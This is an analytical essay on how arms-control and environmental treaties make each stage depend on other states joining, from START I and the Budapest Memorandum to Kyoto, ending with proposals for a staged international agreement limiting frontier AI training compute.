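Under the Convention, an extension delayed the deadline only for the party that received it. The extension in the American outline of 1962 would have kept all the parties in the same stage. Negotiators considered other versions of a shared delay in the 1980s. Under a French plan of 1985, which Bernauer describes, no country would start a new stage of destruction until every owner of chemical weapons had finished the last one. The Soviet-American agreement of 1990 was milder, and said only that if one country fell behind, the other did not have to destroy its weapons any faster.

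| Rule | What India owes if Russia falls behind |
|---|---|
| French plan of 1985 | Nothing more until Russia completes the stage |
| Rule of the 1990 agreement, if extended to India | Destruction at Russia's pace |
| Convention | Full destruction by India's own deadline |

If the French rule had applied to the Convention's four steps, India could have stopped at 20 percent until 2007, when Russia reached that level, and would then have had to wait again at 45 percent. Instead, India finished destroying its stockpile in March 2009, when Russia still had more than half of its own.

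A shared delay protects each state from disarming ahead of its rivals, but it lets the slowest party hold up all the others, whether it is short of money or stalling on purpose. If late parties are instead excused one at a time, the rest can keep disarming, but they must accept a temporary imbalance. The Convention's parties could accept it because the late weapons were in declared depots that inspectors visited, and their owners could not legally add to them or use them. Many were also decades old and leaking. Excusing a late party would have been much harder if it could have used the extra time to improve its weapons.

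## Nuclear reductions that waited for other states, from START I to New START

On 31 July 1991, President Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons instead of only limiting them. Each country had more than 10,000 warheads deployed on such weapons in 1990, and the treaty required each to cut that number to 6,000 within seven years. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had to ratify it. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up, leaving its long-range weapons in four independent countries. Russia then refused to let START I take effect until the other three had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to join, in December 1994, in return for money, fuel and security promises.

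### The Lisbon Protocol and Russia's condition

Ukraine had inherited more strategic (long-range) warheads than Britain, France and China had combined, according to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history of the negotiations by a former American ambassador to Kyiv. The warhead estimates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

| | Belarus | Kazakhstan | Ukraine |
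|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads in 1991 | 100 | 1,410 | 1,900 |
| Ratified START I | February 1993 | July 1992 | February 1994 |
| Joined the NPT | July 1993 | February 1994 | December 1994 |
| Last strategic weapons left | November 1996 | April 1995 | June 1996 |

Secretary of State James Baker wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet collapse. Some American officials thought a nuclear-armed Ukraine might be safer from Russia, but nobody in Washington challenged Baker. In January 1992 his negotiators offered the four governments a choice. Russia could settle START I with the United States and make its own arrangements with its neighbours, or all five countries could sign a new agreement. Russia preferred the first option, but the other three wanted to become treaty parties in their own right, and they did.

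The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992. In it, the four former Soviet states took over the Soviet Union's START I obligations. Article V also required Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, the leaders of these three states promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years.

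Under Article VI, START I would enter into force once all five countries had ratified it and exchanged their ratification documents. The article did not mention the NPT, so START I could have taken effect while Ukraine was still outside the NPT and in breach of its promise to join.

Russia's parliament closed this gap on 4 November 1992, when it approved START I on the condition that Russia would not exchange documents until the other three had fulfilled their Lisbon obligations, including joining the NPT (FAS chronology, 1995). According to the PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024), the three also had to conclude agreements with Russia on carrying out START I.

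Russia alone had imposed this accession condition, which concerned membership of a different treaty. It had good reason to do so, since it did not want to cut its forces while a neighbour kept a large arsenal. But the condition also gave Ukraine influence over Washington, because the United States was eager to bring START I into force and move on to START II. That treaty, signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

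### Ukraine's bargaining position

Belarus and Kazakhstan soon agreed to join the NPT. Ukraine had declared in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. But Budjeryn (2022) points out in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* that some important Ukrainian politicians later contested the plan to join the NPT. They worried about Russian claims to Crimea and wanted to keep a deterrent.

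Despite their number, the weapons were of limited use to Ukraine. Soon after independence, missile force officers told Ukrainian officials what keeping them would involve. The warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before the end of the decade. Ukraine had no test site and did not produce tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's explosion and must be replaced regularly. Building what was missing would have cost billions of dollars. The governments in Moscow and Kyiv also said that launching a missile from Ukraine required orders from both.

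The Ukrainian government decided to give the weapons up but did not publish this assessment. Pifer suggests that publishing it could have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. In return for the weapons, the government wanted protection for Ukraine's borders, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how the weapons were eliminated.

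Ukraine had already learned the risk of giving up weapons before discussing payment. In the first months of 1992, Russia removed all the tactical, or short-range, nuclear weapons from Ukraine. President Kravchuk halted the transfers in March because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons. He resumed them within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling, but Ukraine received no payment for the uranium at the time.

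### Two conditions that blocked each other

Russia offered fuel for Ukrainian power stations in exchange for the warheads, but it rejected Ukraine's claim to own them. The NPT recognises only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and it has no category for a temporary owner. Russian diplomats argued that if Ukraine owned the warheads, it could not join the treaty as a non-nuclear state. In July 1993 the Ukrainian parliament still voted 226 to 15 to assert ownership.

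In September, Presidents Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced a deal at Massandra in Crimea under which Ukraine would transfer every warhead within two years of ratifying START I. The deal collapsed almost at once, amid criticism in Kyiv and a dispute over whether Ukraine had agreed to transfer "all" the weapons, a word Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser had reportedly crossed out.

On 18 November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament ratified START I, but with 13 reservations and recommendations (Supreme Rada of Ukraine, 1993). It declared that Article V, the promise to join the NPT, did not bind Ukraine. It agreed to eliminate only 36 percent of the launchers and 42 percent of the warheads. The Los Angeles Times (1993) put this at 63 of 176 missiles and 520 of their 1,240 warheads.

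Ukraine would exchange ratification documents only after receiving security guarantees, aid and compensation, including payment for the tactical weapons removed in 1992. Its parliament would reconsider joining the NPT once START I was in force. But Russia would not let START I enter into force until Ukraine had joined the NPT. If both governments had kept to these positions, neither step could have happened.

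The Russian government called the resolution a gross violation of Ukraine's obligations, in a statement circulated by its UN ambassador (Vorontsov (1993), in *Letter dated 26 November 1993 from the Permanent Representative*). It said it could no longer service the missiles in Ukraine, because helping a state that claimed to own them would break the NPT. It also raised the possibility of UN Security Council action.

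### The Trilateral Statement and what Ukraine received

American officials had taken part directly in the talks since August, and after the vote they pressed for a settlement in time for President Clinton's visit to Moscow. Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement there on 14 January 1994. Under its terms, Ukraine and Russia began an exchange before either treaty question was settled. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, so neither country had to deliver everything before receiving anything in return.

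Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start producing the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The presidents put two other promises in private letters because they were too sensitive to publish. Kravchuk promised that the last warhead would leave by 1 June 1996, which his parliament might have considered too soon. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical weapons, which other former Soviet republics might also have claimed had they known about it.

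| What Ukraine wanted | What it received |
|---|---|
| Payment for uranium in the strategic warheads | Fuel for its nuclear power stations |
| Payment for the tactical warheads removed in 1992 | Russia's write-off of $400–520 million in debt |
| Help with destroying missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million from the United States |
| Proof that Russia would not reuse the warheads | The right to monitor their dismantling |
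| Guarantees of its security | Political assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain |

These terms were fairly cheap for Russia and the United States. Ukraine owed Russia up to $2 billion for gas and was unlikely to pay, so the write-off cost Russia little. Belarus and Kazakhstan also benefited from Ukraine's resistance, because the Trilateral Statement promised them compensation for their uranium too.

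On 3 February 1994 the Ukrainian parliament dropped its reservation on Article V, which allowed the exchange of documents to go ahead. It still did not approve membership of the NPT. The first 60 warheads left for Russia in March, nine months before START I took effect.

Leonid Kuchma, who became president in July, persuaded parliament to approve the NPT on 16 November by 301 votes to 8. But the resolution again described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. American and British lawyers were willing to accept it, while Russia insisted on a clear statement that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. Nobody expected parliament to vote again, so the Americans suggested that Kuchma submit the resolution with a diplomatic note stating Ukraine's non-nuclear status. Negotiators agreed on the note's wording only hours before the leaders met in Budapest on 5 December. Ukraine joined the NPT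 that morning, and START I entered into force at the same ceremony, more than three years after Bush and Gorbachev signed it.

The exchange of fuel for warheads worked well. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt write-off threatened to delay the last shipments, but the two governments settled it in time for the final trains to leave on 31 May.

### What the assurances were worth

At the Budapest ceremony, the United States, Russia and Britain also signed the memorandum giving Ukraine security assurances. They reaffirmed that they would respect its borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, and not use nuclear weapons against it unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in an attack. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would ask the UN Security Council to help. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. France and China made separate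 pledges.

Most of these assurances repeated promises the three governments had already made to other states. The Americans refused to sign a treaty that would need Senate approval. They chose the word "assurance" because "guarantee" suggested the kind of commitment they had made to their NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so American diplomats read their interpretation into the negotiating record, and the other two delegations confirmed it.

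Russia broke the memorandum in 2014 by seizing Crimea. Ukraine called for the promised consultations, but Russia refused to attend (Cruise, 2026, *The Budapest Memorandum*). In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The clause on the UN Security Council covered only nuclear attacks and threats, and Russia could veto any action the Council might take. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

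The Budapest Memorandum failed partly because of the order in which each side had to meet its obligations. While Ukraine still had warheads, it could stop shipping them to Russia if the promised reactor fuel did not arrive. The security assurances mattered most after 1996, when Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. The Trilateral Statement set no penalty for breaking those assurances, and no outside force was ready to enforce them.

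In an interview with *The Rest Is Politics*, President Zelensky called the bargain a big mistake and said Ukraine should have received at least NATO membership. He added that Russia was attacking Ukraine with strategic aircraft that Ukraine had once handed over. Some of these were bombers that Russia acquired in the late 1990s, usually in return for cancelling debt.

It is less clear that Ukraine could have kept a working deterrent, because it would have had to replace ageing warheads during an economic collapse, with Russia and the United States both opposed. A better bargain would probably have included stronger protection, which Ukraine is still seeking. In May 2026 Hungary's prime minister, Péter Magyar, called for guarantees that would compel governments to keep their word, according to *Ukraine must receive effective security guarantees, not ones like Budapest Memorandum*. That November,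 President Trump said he did not want to discuss guarantees before a peace deal. The Khaleej Times commentary *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) warned that officials in Iran, North Korea and South Korea were watching to see what a country gets for staying non-nuclear.

### Plans that started with the largest arsenals

Russia's condition made cuts to the two largest arsenals depend on three states with smaller ones joining. In January 1986 Gorbachev had proposed the opposite order, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would begin cutting at once and the other nuclear powers would join at a second stage. His statement, which Potyarkin and Kortunov reprint, called for eliminating every nuclear weapon by the end of 1999.

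| Stage | United States and Soviet Union | Other nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| One: from 1986, for five to eight years | Halve the weapons that can reach each other, to at most 6,000 warheads each; destroy medium-range missiles in Europe; stop testing | Britain and France promise not to build up |
| Two: from 1990 at the latest, for five to seven years | Complete the first cuts; reduce medium-range weapons further; freeze and later destroy tactical weapons | Freeze arsenals, keep none abroad and stop testing; later destroy tactical weapons |
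| Three: from 1995 at the latest, to the end of 1999 | Destroy all remaining weapons | Destroy all remaining weapons |

Gorbachev's one condition for the first stage was that both countries give up developing and testing weapons for use in space, which meant ending President Reagan's programme to build a missile shield. In the second stage, the ban would extend to other major industrial powers, whose participation would be "obligatory".

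The stages could overlap. If the first had taken the full eight years, it would have run until 1994, but the second was due to start by 1990. Britain, France and China would then have frozen their arsenals while the superpowers were still making their first cuts. Only one later step clearly required an earlier one to be complete, as all nuclear powers would destroy their tactical weapons after the superpowers had finished halving their strategic ones.

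The statement did not cover what would happen if China or France refused to join. As in the plans of 1962, a holdout would have mattered little at first but a great deal by the end. Even with a holdout, the superpowers would have been under pressure to finish by the fixed date of 1999.

Gorbachev had already made the first stage less dependent on other states. In October 1985 the Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, wanted to keep enough medium-range missiles in Europe to match the British and French ones. Three months later, Gorbachev asked only that Britain and France not build up. He dropped that demand too in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles. START I then set the same limit of 6,000 warheads as his first stage, to be reached in seven years. The two largest powers had therefore agreed to most of the first stage by 1991, but they had no treaty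 to bring the others into a second.

Two later plans kept this order. In June 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, proposed to the UN General Assembly that all nuclear weapons be eliminated by 2010. The superpowers would halve their strategic arsenals by 1994, and the other nuclear powers would join the reductions from 1995. Countries able to build a bomb, including India, would promise at the start not to do so. Global Zero, an international campaign founded in 2008, proposed four phases ending in 2030. The United States and Russia would first agree to cut to 1,000 warheads each. They would then cut to 500, as long as all other nuclear-armed countries froze their arsenals and later made proportionate cuts. This was a true accession condition, so North Korea or Pakistan could have stopped the American and Russian cuts at 1,000.

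### The dispute over China

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and did not depend on any other country. It was due to expire in February 2021 but could be extended once, by up to five years. In his first term, President Trump wanted China to join talks on a broader agreement, and his negotiators withheld the extension while they pressed for that agreement. China declined, pointing out that its arsenal was far smaller, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) explains. President Biden extended New START without China two days before it would have lapsed.

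The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads available for military use, Russia 4,300 and China 600. Russia and the United States each had over 1,000 more awaiting dismantlement. China's total had more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

American officials argue that they can no longer plan their forces around Russia alone. A limit designed to match Russia may leave the United States with too few weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February 2026 that real arms control was impossible without China because its arsenal was large and growing quickly.

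China's government says the countries with the largest arsenals must make drastic cuts first. In 1982 it asked the superpowers to stop testing and producing nuclear weapons and to halve their stocks before others joined. In recent statements it has not said how deep the cuts must be, so nobody can tell when it would be obliged to take part. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first and says it keeps only the minimum it needs to retaliate. Inspections of a small force might reveal where it is vulnerable. American missile defence adds to the concern, because defences that could not stop thousands of Russian warheads might stop the few Chinese ones that survived a first strike.

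The two governments would also have to agree on the terms on which China would join. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would allow China to build many more than it has. A freeze would leave the United States with about six times as many warheads as China, and equality at China's 2025 level would require the United States to give up more than four-fifths of its own. China's position is that the largest arsenals should shrink first, as in Gorbachev's plan, but it does not include dates or numbers as his did. Since before 1962, China has been wary of agreements made without it. Russia demands that any wider treaty also include Britain and France.

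While this dispute continued, New START was weakening. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally accepted it.

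New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used the only extension, so every limit lapsed, and no new treaty was ready to replace it. Trump called New START a badly negotiated deal that Russia was violating, and said American experts should work on a better one. The Chinese foreign ministry said China would not take part in nuclear disarmament talks at that stage. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Either country could abandon this arrangement without notice, and no inspectors could check compliance.

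## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The progress of seven plans and treaties depended on other states joining. The plans and treaties differed in which states had to join and in what the others could do while they waited.

| Case | Who had to join | What waited | Who decided | Extension or waiver | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American outline, August 1962 | All militarily significant states, then all states with armed forces | Stages II and III | Two-thirds of the Control Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Extension of up to three months | No transition; unclear whether Stage I limits continue | Never adopted |
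| Soviet draft, 1962 | Permanent members of the UN Security Council, their allies and some non-aligned states | Entry into force | Each required state, by ratifying | Neither | No treaty | Never adopted |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | Every eligible state in the region and six outside governments | Entry into force for the whole zone | Each required state, by ratifying | Waiver | Only states that waive are bound | In force since 1968; whole region since 2002 |
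| Soviet-American chemical weapons agreement, 1990 | Enough states, in the parties' judgement | Destruction of the last 500 tons each | A majority of the parties present, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Neither | Both keep 500 tons | Never in force |
| START I, with Russia's condition of 1992 | Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, as members of the NPT | Entry into force | Russia | Neither | No binding cuts | In force since December 1994 until 2009 |
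| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | Entry into force | Each state, by ratifying | Extensions for destruction only | No treaty | In force since 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 44 listed states | Entry into force | Each required state, by ratifying | Neither | No binding ban | Not in force; 35 of the 44 have ratified |

In five of these cases, the condition that all required states join applied to entry into force. It applied to a later step only in the American outline and the 1990 agreement, and neither took effect. The cases therefore include no example of states completing a stage of disarmament and then having to wait for another state to join.

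If the condition failed, no state had to make the next cut, though under the Treaty of Tlatelolco a state could choose to be bound anyway. This default suited any government content with the status quo.

The drafters identified the required states by name, by description or by number. A list of names makes clear which states are missing, but it is hard to change. A description such as "militarily significant" can cover different states as circumstances change, but governments may disagree about which states it covers. A number is easy to check, but it can be reached without the states that matter most.

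Some texts combined these methods. The outline that Stevenson circulated required the United States, the Soviet Union and "an agreed number" of states from a list that it left blank to join before the treaty took effect. In September 1965 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that would take effect once all parties with such weapons had ratified it. The final NPT instead required ratification by three named states (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and forty others. It took effect in 1970. France and China did not join until 1992, so a rule that required every nuclear power to join would have delayed the treaty by 22 years.

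Russia's parliament added its condition on START I after the negotiators had finished. In its 1959 declaration, the USSR Government had proposed to rule out this kind of addition by barring anyone from making the disarmament programme depend on conditions outside the agreement.

### Why states need a threshold

Economists have studied participation thresholds mainly in environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can make a state keep its word. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

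Suppose ten states share the same polluted air. Each state that cleans up pays 3 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit worth 1. If all ten clean up, each receives 10 and pays 3, a net gain of 7. But a state that cleans up alone receives 1 and pays 3, a net loss of 2. Even if the other nine were certain to clean up, the tenth would gain 9 by doing nothing and only 7 by cleaning up too.

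A small group can still cooperate. Four members would each receive 4 and give up 3, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other three would only break even and would have no reason to continue, and if they stopped, the leaver would lose its gain too. But a fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4 outside and would net 2 inside. With only four states contributing, the ten together gain 28 out of a possible 70.

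If a hundred states shared the air, the stable group would still have four members. Together, the hundred states would gain 388 of a possible 9,700, or 4 percent, compared with 40 percent for the ten. This model is much simpler than Barrett's, but it supports a similar conclusion.

In one of Barrett's two models, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, states face the same choice repeatedly and can punish a state that cheats, but only with punishments they would not want to renegotiate away. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

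A threshold removes any gain from staying out. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have joined, a state that stays out gets nothing, because the other nine do not act either, while joining gives it a payoff of 7.

Requiring every state to join works only if every state wants the result. Suppose one of ten states values each state's clean-up at 0.2 instead of 1. If all ten join, it gains 2 but its own clean-up costs 3, so it refuses and everybody gets nothing. With a threshold of nine, the other nine go ahead without it and net 6 each.

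| Rule | Each member nets | The reluctant state gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold, four join | 1 | 0.8 |
| Threshold of ten | 0, because the treaty fails | 0 |
| Threshold of nine | 6 | 1.8 |

The reluctant state does best under a threshold of nine, although it does not intend to join. This helps explain why governments in real negotiations agree to a minimum number of treaty members even when they expect to stay outside, a question that Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) raised in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*. In their model, countries first choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally decide how much to do. Some countries join and others do not, and the minimum holds the members together. Countries that expect to stay out accept the minimum because they benefit from what the members do.

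The threshold also affects how much a reluctant state can demand for joining. In the example, the other nine could give it slightly more than 1 to make up for its loss. But if the rule requires all ten, each of the others would lose 7 if it stayed out, so it could demand almost 63 in total. With a threshold of nine, its membership would add only 1 to what each of the others gets, and it could demand at most 9. As a required party to START I, Ukraine had the stronger bargaining position.

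An absolute rule has another weakness in this model. If nine of the ten states have joined, they would be better off breaking their own rule, since going ahead without the tenth would give them 6 each instead of nothing. The tenth may expect this and stay out.

### The effect of numbers

A long list of required states can keep a treaty from taking effect even when each state is very likely to join. Suppose each state has a 98 percent chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that all of them join is about 94 percent for three states, 82 percent for ten, and 41 percent for 44, the number in the test ban's Annex 2. If the treaty could take effect with up to two of the 44 missing, its chance of doing so would be about 94 percent.

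Governments do not decide independently of one another. If Pakistan were certain to ratify as soon as India did, only one of the two decisions would be uncertain, and the odds of all required states joining would improve. But if two rivals each wait for the other, neither will join, even if both say they are willing.

Some states are also less likely to ratify than others. Suppose 36 of the 44 states were certain to ratify, and each of the eight with nuclear weapons, or close to having them, had an independent 50% chance. The probability that all 44 would join is then 1 in 256. Those eight states account for nearly all the difficulty, so shortening the list to them would not have helped much.

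### Why arms are different

Barrett did not develop his theory for weapons, and in a later article he limited his argument to shared resources such as migratory tuna, the Black Sea and the ozone layer (Barrett 1999). These problems resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A country that keeps overfishing takes advantage of the others' restraint but does not gain the ability to invade them.

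A country that keeps its weapons while others disarm may be able to leave them worse off than they would be without a treaty. Suppose the ten states are scrapping weapons instead of cleaning the air, with the same costs and benefits, and nine go ahead without the tenth. Each of the nine gains 6, minus whatever it loses by being exposed to an armed outsider. If the outsider is weak and the loss is 2, each still gains 4. If the outsider is strong and the loss is 8, each ends up with a net loss of 2.

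A low threshold can therefore be unsafe for arms treaties even though it works well for pollution treaties. The danger also grows as the parties disarm, which supports the American outline's requirement that membership widen.

The threshold is also more believable when the state outside the treaty is a dangerous rival. The other states would not disarm without it, so it cannot expect them to disarm if it refuses to join. In a treaty to reduce air pollution, by contrast, nine states would be tempted to go ahead without a tenth.

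Requiring every listed state to join is reasonable when any one of them could undo the benefits for the rest. The list should also be short, and each state on it should either want the result or be open to joining in exchange for something. Russia's condition on START I met these tests, since it covered only three neighbours and the United States was willing to help pay for their agreement.

The test ban's list of required states only partly met them. There was a military case for requiring India and Pakistan to join, but none for requiring countries such as Peru or Bangladesh.

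Votes on transitions between stages also lack an outside enforcer. A two-thirds vote under the Soviet draft could not have made the United States scrap its missiles, so the veto in the American amendment of August 1962 only formalised a power both superpowers already had.

### Counting shares of the problem

A treaty can also base its threshold on how much of the problem its members account for. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. The rule in UNEP's *Article 16* required at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the rule allowed.

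Eleven small countries could not have brought the treaty into force by themselves. Only a state or group of states with more than a third of world consumption could have blocked it, so no small country could have done so alone. The drafters also did not need to name particular states, which caused the test ban negotiators considerable trouble.

The Montreal Protocol also reversed the usual default. It originally required parties to halve consumption of the main CFCs from 1998 unless they decided otherwise, according to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), a reprint of the text. Blocking the cut took a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had to represent two-thirds of consumption.

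In a body of 15 members, six could block the next stage under the American outline because moving on required ten votes, whereas under the Montreal rule six could ensure that the cut went ahead because stopping it would take ten. The Montreal parties never had to test this rule, because in 1990 they replaced the halving with a complete phase-out.

A default of this kind suits CFCs better than missiles. A country that went ahead with the next cut in CFCs despite doubts risked some expense, but cutting its missiles when a rival might have hidden some would have risked its security.

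The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, also required both a minimum number of parties and a minimum share of emissions to enter into force. According to the United Nations treaty record (1997), it needed 55 parties, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

No single country could block Kyoto under this rule at first. Even without the United States, which had the largest share at about 36 percent, the others could reach 55 percent. But after President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, only about 64 percent remained. Russia had 17 percent, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, so the others could reach only about 47 percent without it. The American withdrawal therefore made Russia a required state, although the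 treaty did not name it.

Russia had good reasons to ratify in any case. Its emissions had fallen sharply as Soviet industry declined, so it could expect to earn money from carbon credits. fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* also mentioned its large reserves of natural gas, which pollutes less than coal, and its progress towards joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). In May 2004 the European Union, which wanted Kyoto to take effect, agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO. Russia delivered its ratification that November, which started a 90-day countdown to the protocol's entry into force for 128 parties, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (2004).

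A share threshold prevents small states from holding up a treaty, but it can give a large state great bargaining power if another large state leaves. Drafters can limit this by setting the share low enough for the treaty to take effect even if two large states refuse to join, though it will then cover less of the problem at the start.

Shares also depend on what the drafters measure and when. Montreal used 1986 consumption, while Kyoto used 1990 emissions and counted only developed countries, so China's fast-growing emissions did not affect the threshold. The same difficulty would arise with nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the United States and Russia held 93 percent of the warheads that they and China had available for military use, so a 90 percent threshold would have let a treaty among the three start without China, the country the United States most wanted to include.

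Reaching a threshold also does not make a treaty effective. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that Kyoto's limits were too generous and that stricter ones would not have been enough. He argued that a new treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he doubted that governments would see strong ones as credible or legitimate. He preferred to divide the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases.

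Disarmament negotiators had allowed for a similar approach. The last of the Agreed Principles of 1961 let states carry out some measures early if this did not hold back the full programme. The partial test ban of 1963 was one such measure.

### Protection or excuse?

The record supports reading accession conditions either as protection for cautious governments that would disarm if their rivals did, or as a respectable reason for reluctant governments to do nothing. Both kinds of government behave the same way while a condition is unmet, so the best evidence of a government's motives is what it did once its condition was met or no longer prevented it from acting.

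Russia looks cautious in the case of START I, because it let the treaty take effect as soon as Ukraine had joined the NPT.

The condition Brazil insisted on in the Treaty of Tlatelolco was broader than its actual concern, so Brazil looks more cautious than it was. It waived the remaining requirements soon after Argentina joined, without waiting for Cuba.

The American reserve of chemical weapons is harder to classify. The United States gave up its condition in 1991, before there was a treaty to join. Either the reserve had always been partly a bargaining position, or the Gulf War had convinced the United States that it could do without the reserve.

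The test ban provides the best evidence that requiring every listed state to join gives states an excuse to stay out, since Pakistan and Egypt have both pointed to a rival that has not ratified. But the objections of India and the American Senate would have remained even if every other state had ratified. The requirement did more harm by letting nine governments keep the ban from binding the others than by giving those nine an excuse.

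It is easier to tell caution from reluctance when a state can waive the condition that all required states join first. Any Latin American government that had ratified Tlatelolco could use such a waiver to be bound the same day, so any that held back was plainly choosing not to be bound. The test ban has no such waiver, so Russia could ratify it in 2000 without showing whether it would accept a ban that did not bind the United States.

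The condition seems to have worked best as protection when it covered only the states that the parties had reason to fear. When the list was long, it mostly gave power to governments that had other reasons to refuse. But this judgement rests on very few cases. Only four of the seven treaties in the table went to ratification with their conditions in place, and those four differed in many ways besides their thresholds.

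The governments also chose those thresholds themselves. In the model of Carraro and colleagues, countries set the minimum based on which countries they expect to sign, and real negotiators do the same. The test ban's strict rule reflected existing distrust of the states that might stay out. The chemical weapons negotiators could accept a threshold of any 65 states partly because the two countries with the largest stockpiles had already promised to destroy them. The test ban might therefore have failed to bind the nuclear powers even under an easier rule, and a stricter rule might not have stopped the chemical treaty from succeeding.

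Environmental treaties offer many more examples, since nearly all require a minimum number of ratifications. Even so, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) found that little was known about how well such rules promote cooperation, and used laboratory experiments to study them. Experimenters can give similar groups different tasks and rules and compare the results, but the players do not have to worry that an outsider will attack them after they disarm.

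## Proposals for an AI agreement in stages, and where governments and companies stand

Governments have not begun to negotiate a pause on frontier AI, but people outside government have worked out possible terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a year-by-year story about a deal between the United States and China. Forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses what conditions should be met before such an agreement loosens its limits.

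All three proposals are meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until it can be built safely. Building it safely depends largely on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| | Draft agreement (2025) | Plan A | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Transparency measures, then a full halt | Halt on training, supervised growth, second pause, superintelligence | Five years of limits, then gradual increases |
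| What must be true before limits loosen | Strong evidence that alignment works; exact test left open | Great confidence that AI systems are aligned | Conditions that a new organisation proposes and the parties accept |
| Who must join first | In practice, the United States and China | The United States and China | Assumes NATO members and China |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Governments, by bargaining | The parties |
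| Default in a deadlock | Limits continue | No set rule | Limits probably lapse |

### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

Developers train an AI system by running huge numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the draft agreement limits that number. Nobody may use more than 10^24 calculations (a trillion trillion) to train a system. A developer that plans to use between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and must accept monitoring, while smaller training runs require neither. Further training of a system built before the agreement may use at most 10^23.

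These limits would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Outside monitored sites, an owner could keep only the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, these chips would need about four years to reach the upper limit but only about two weeks to reach the lower one, so some training runs that required approval could go unnoticed.

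A limit on computation weakens over time because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that once took 10^24 operations would take fewer than 4 × 10^22 after three years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence.

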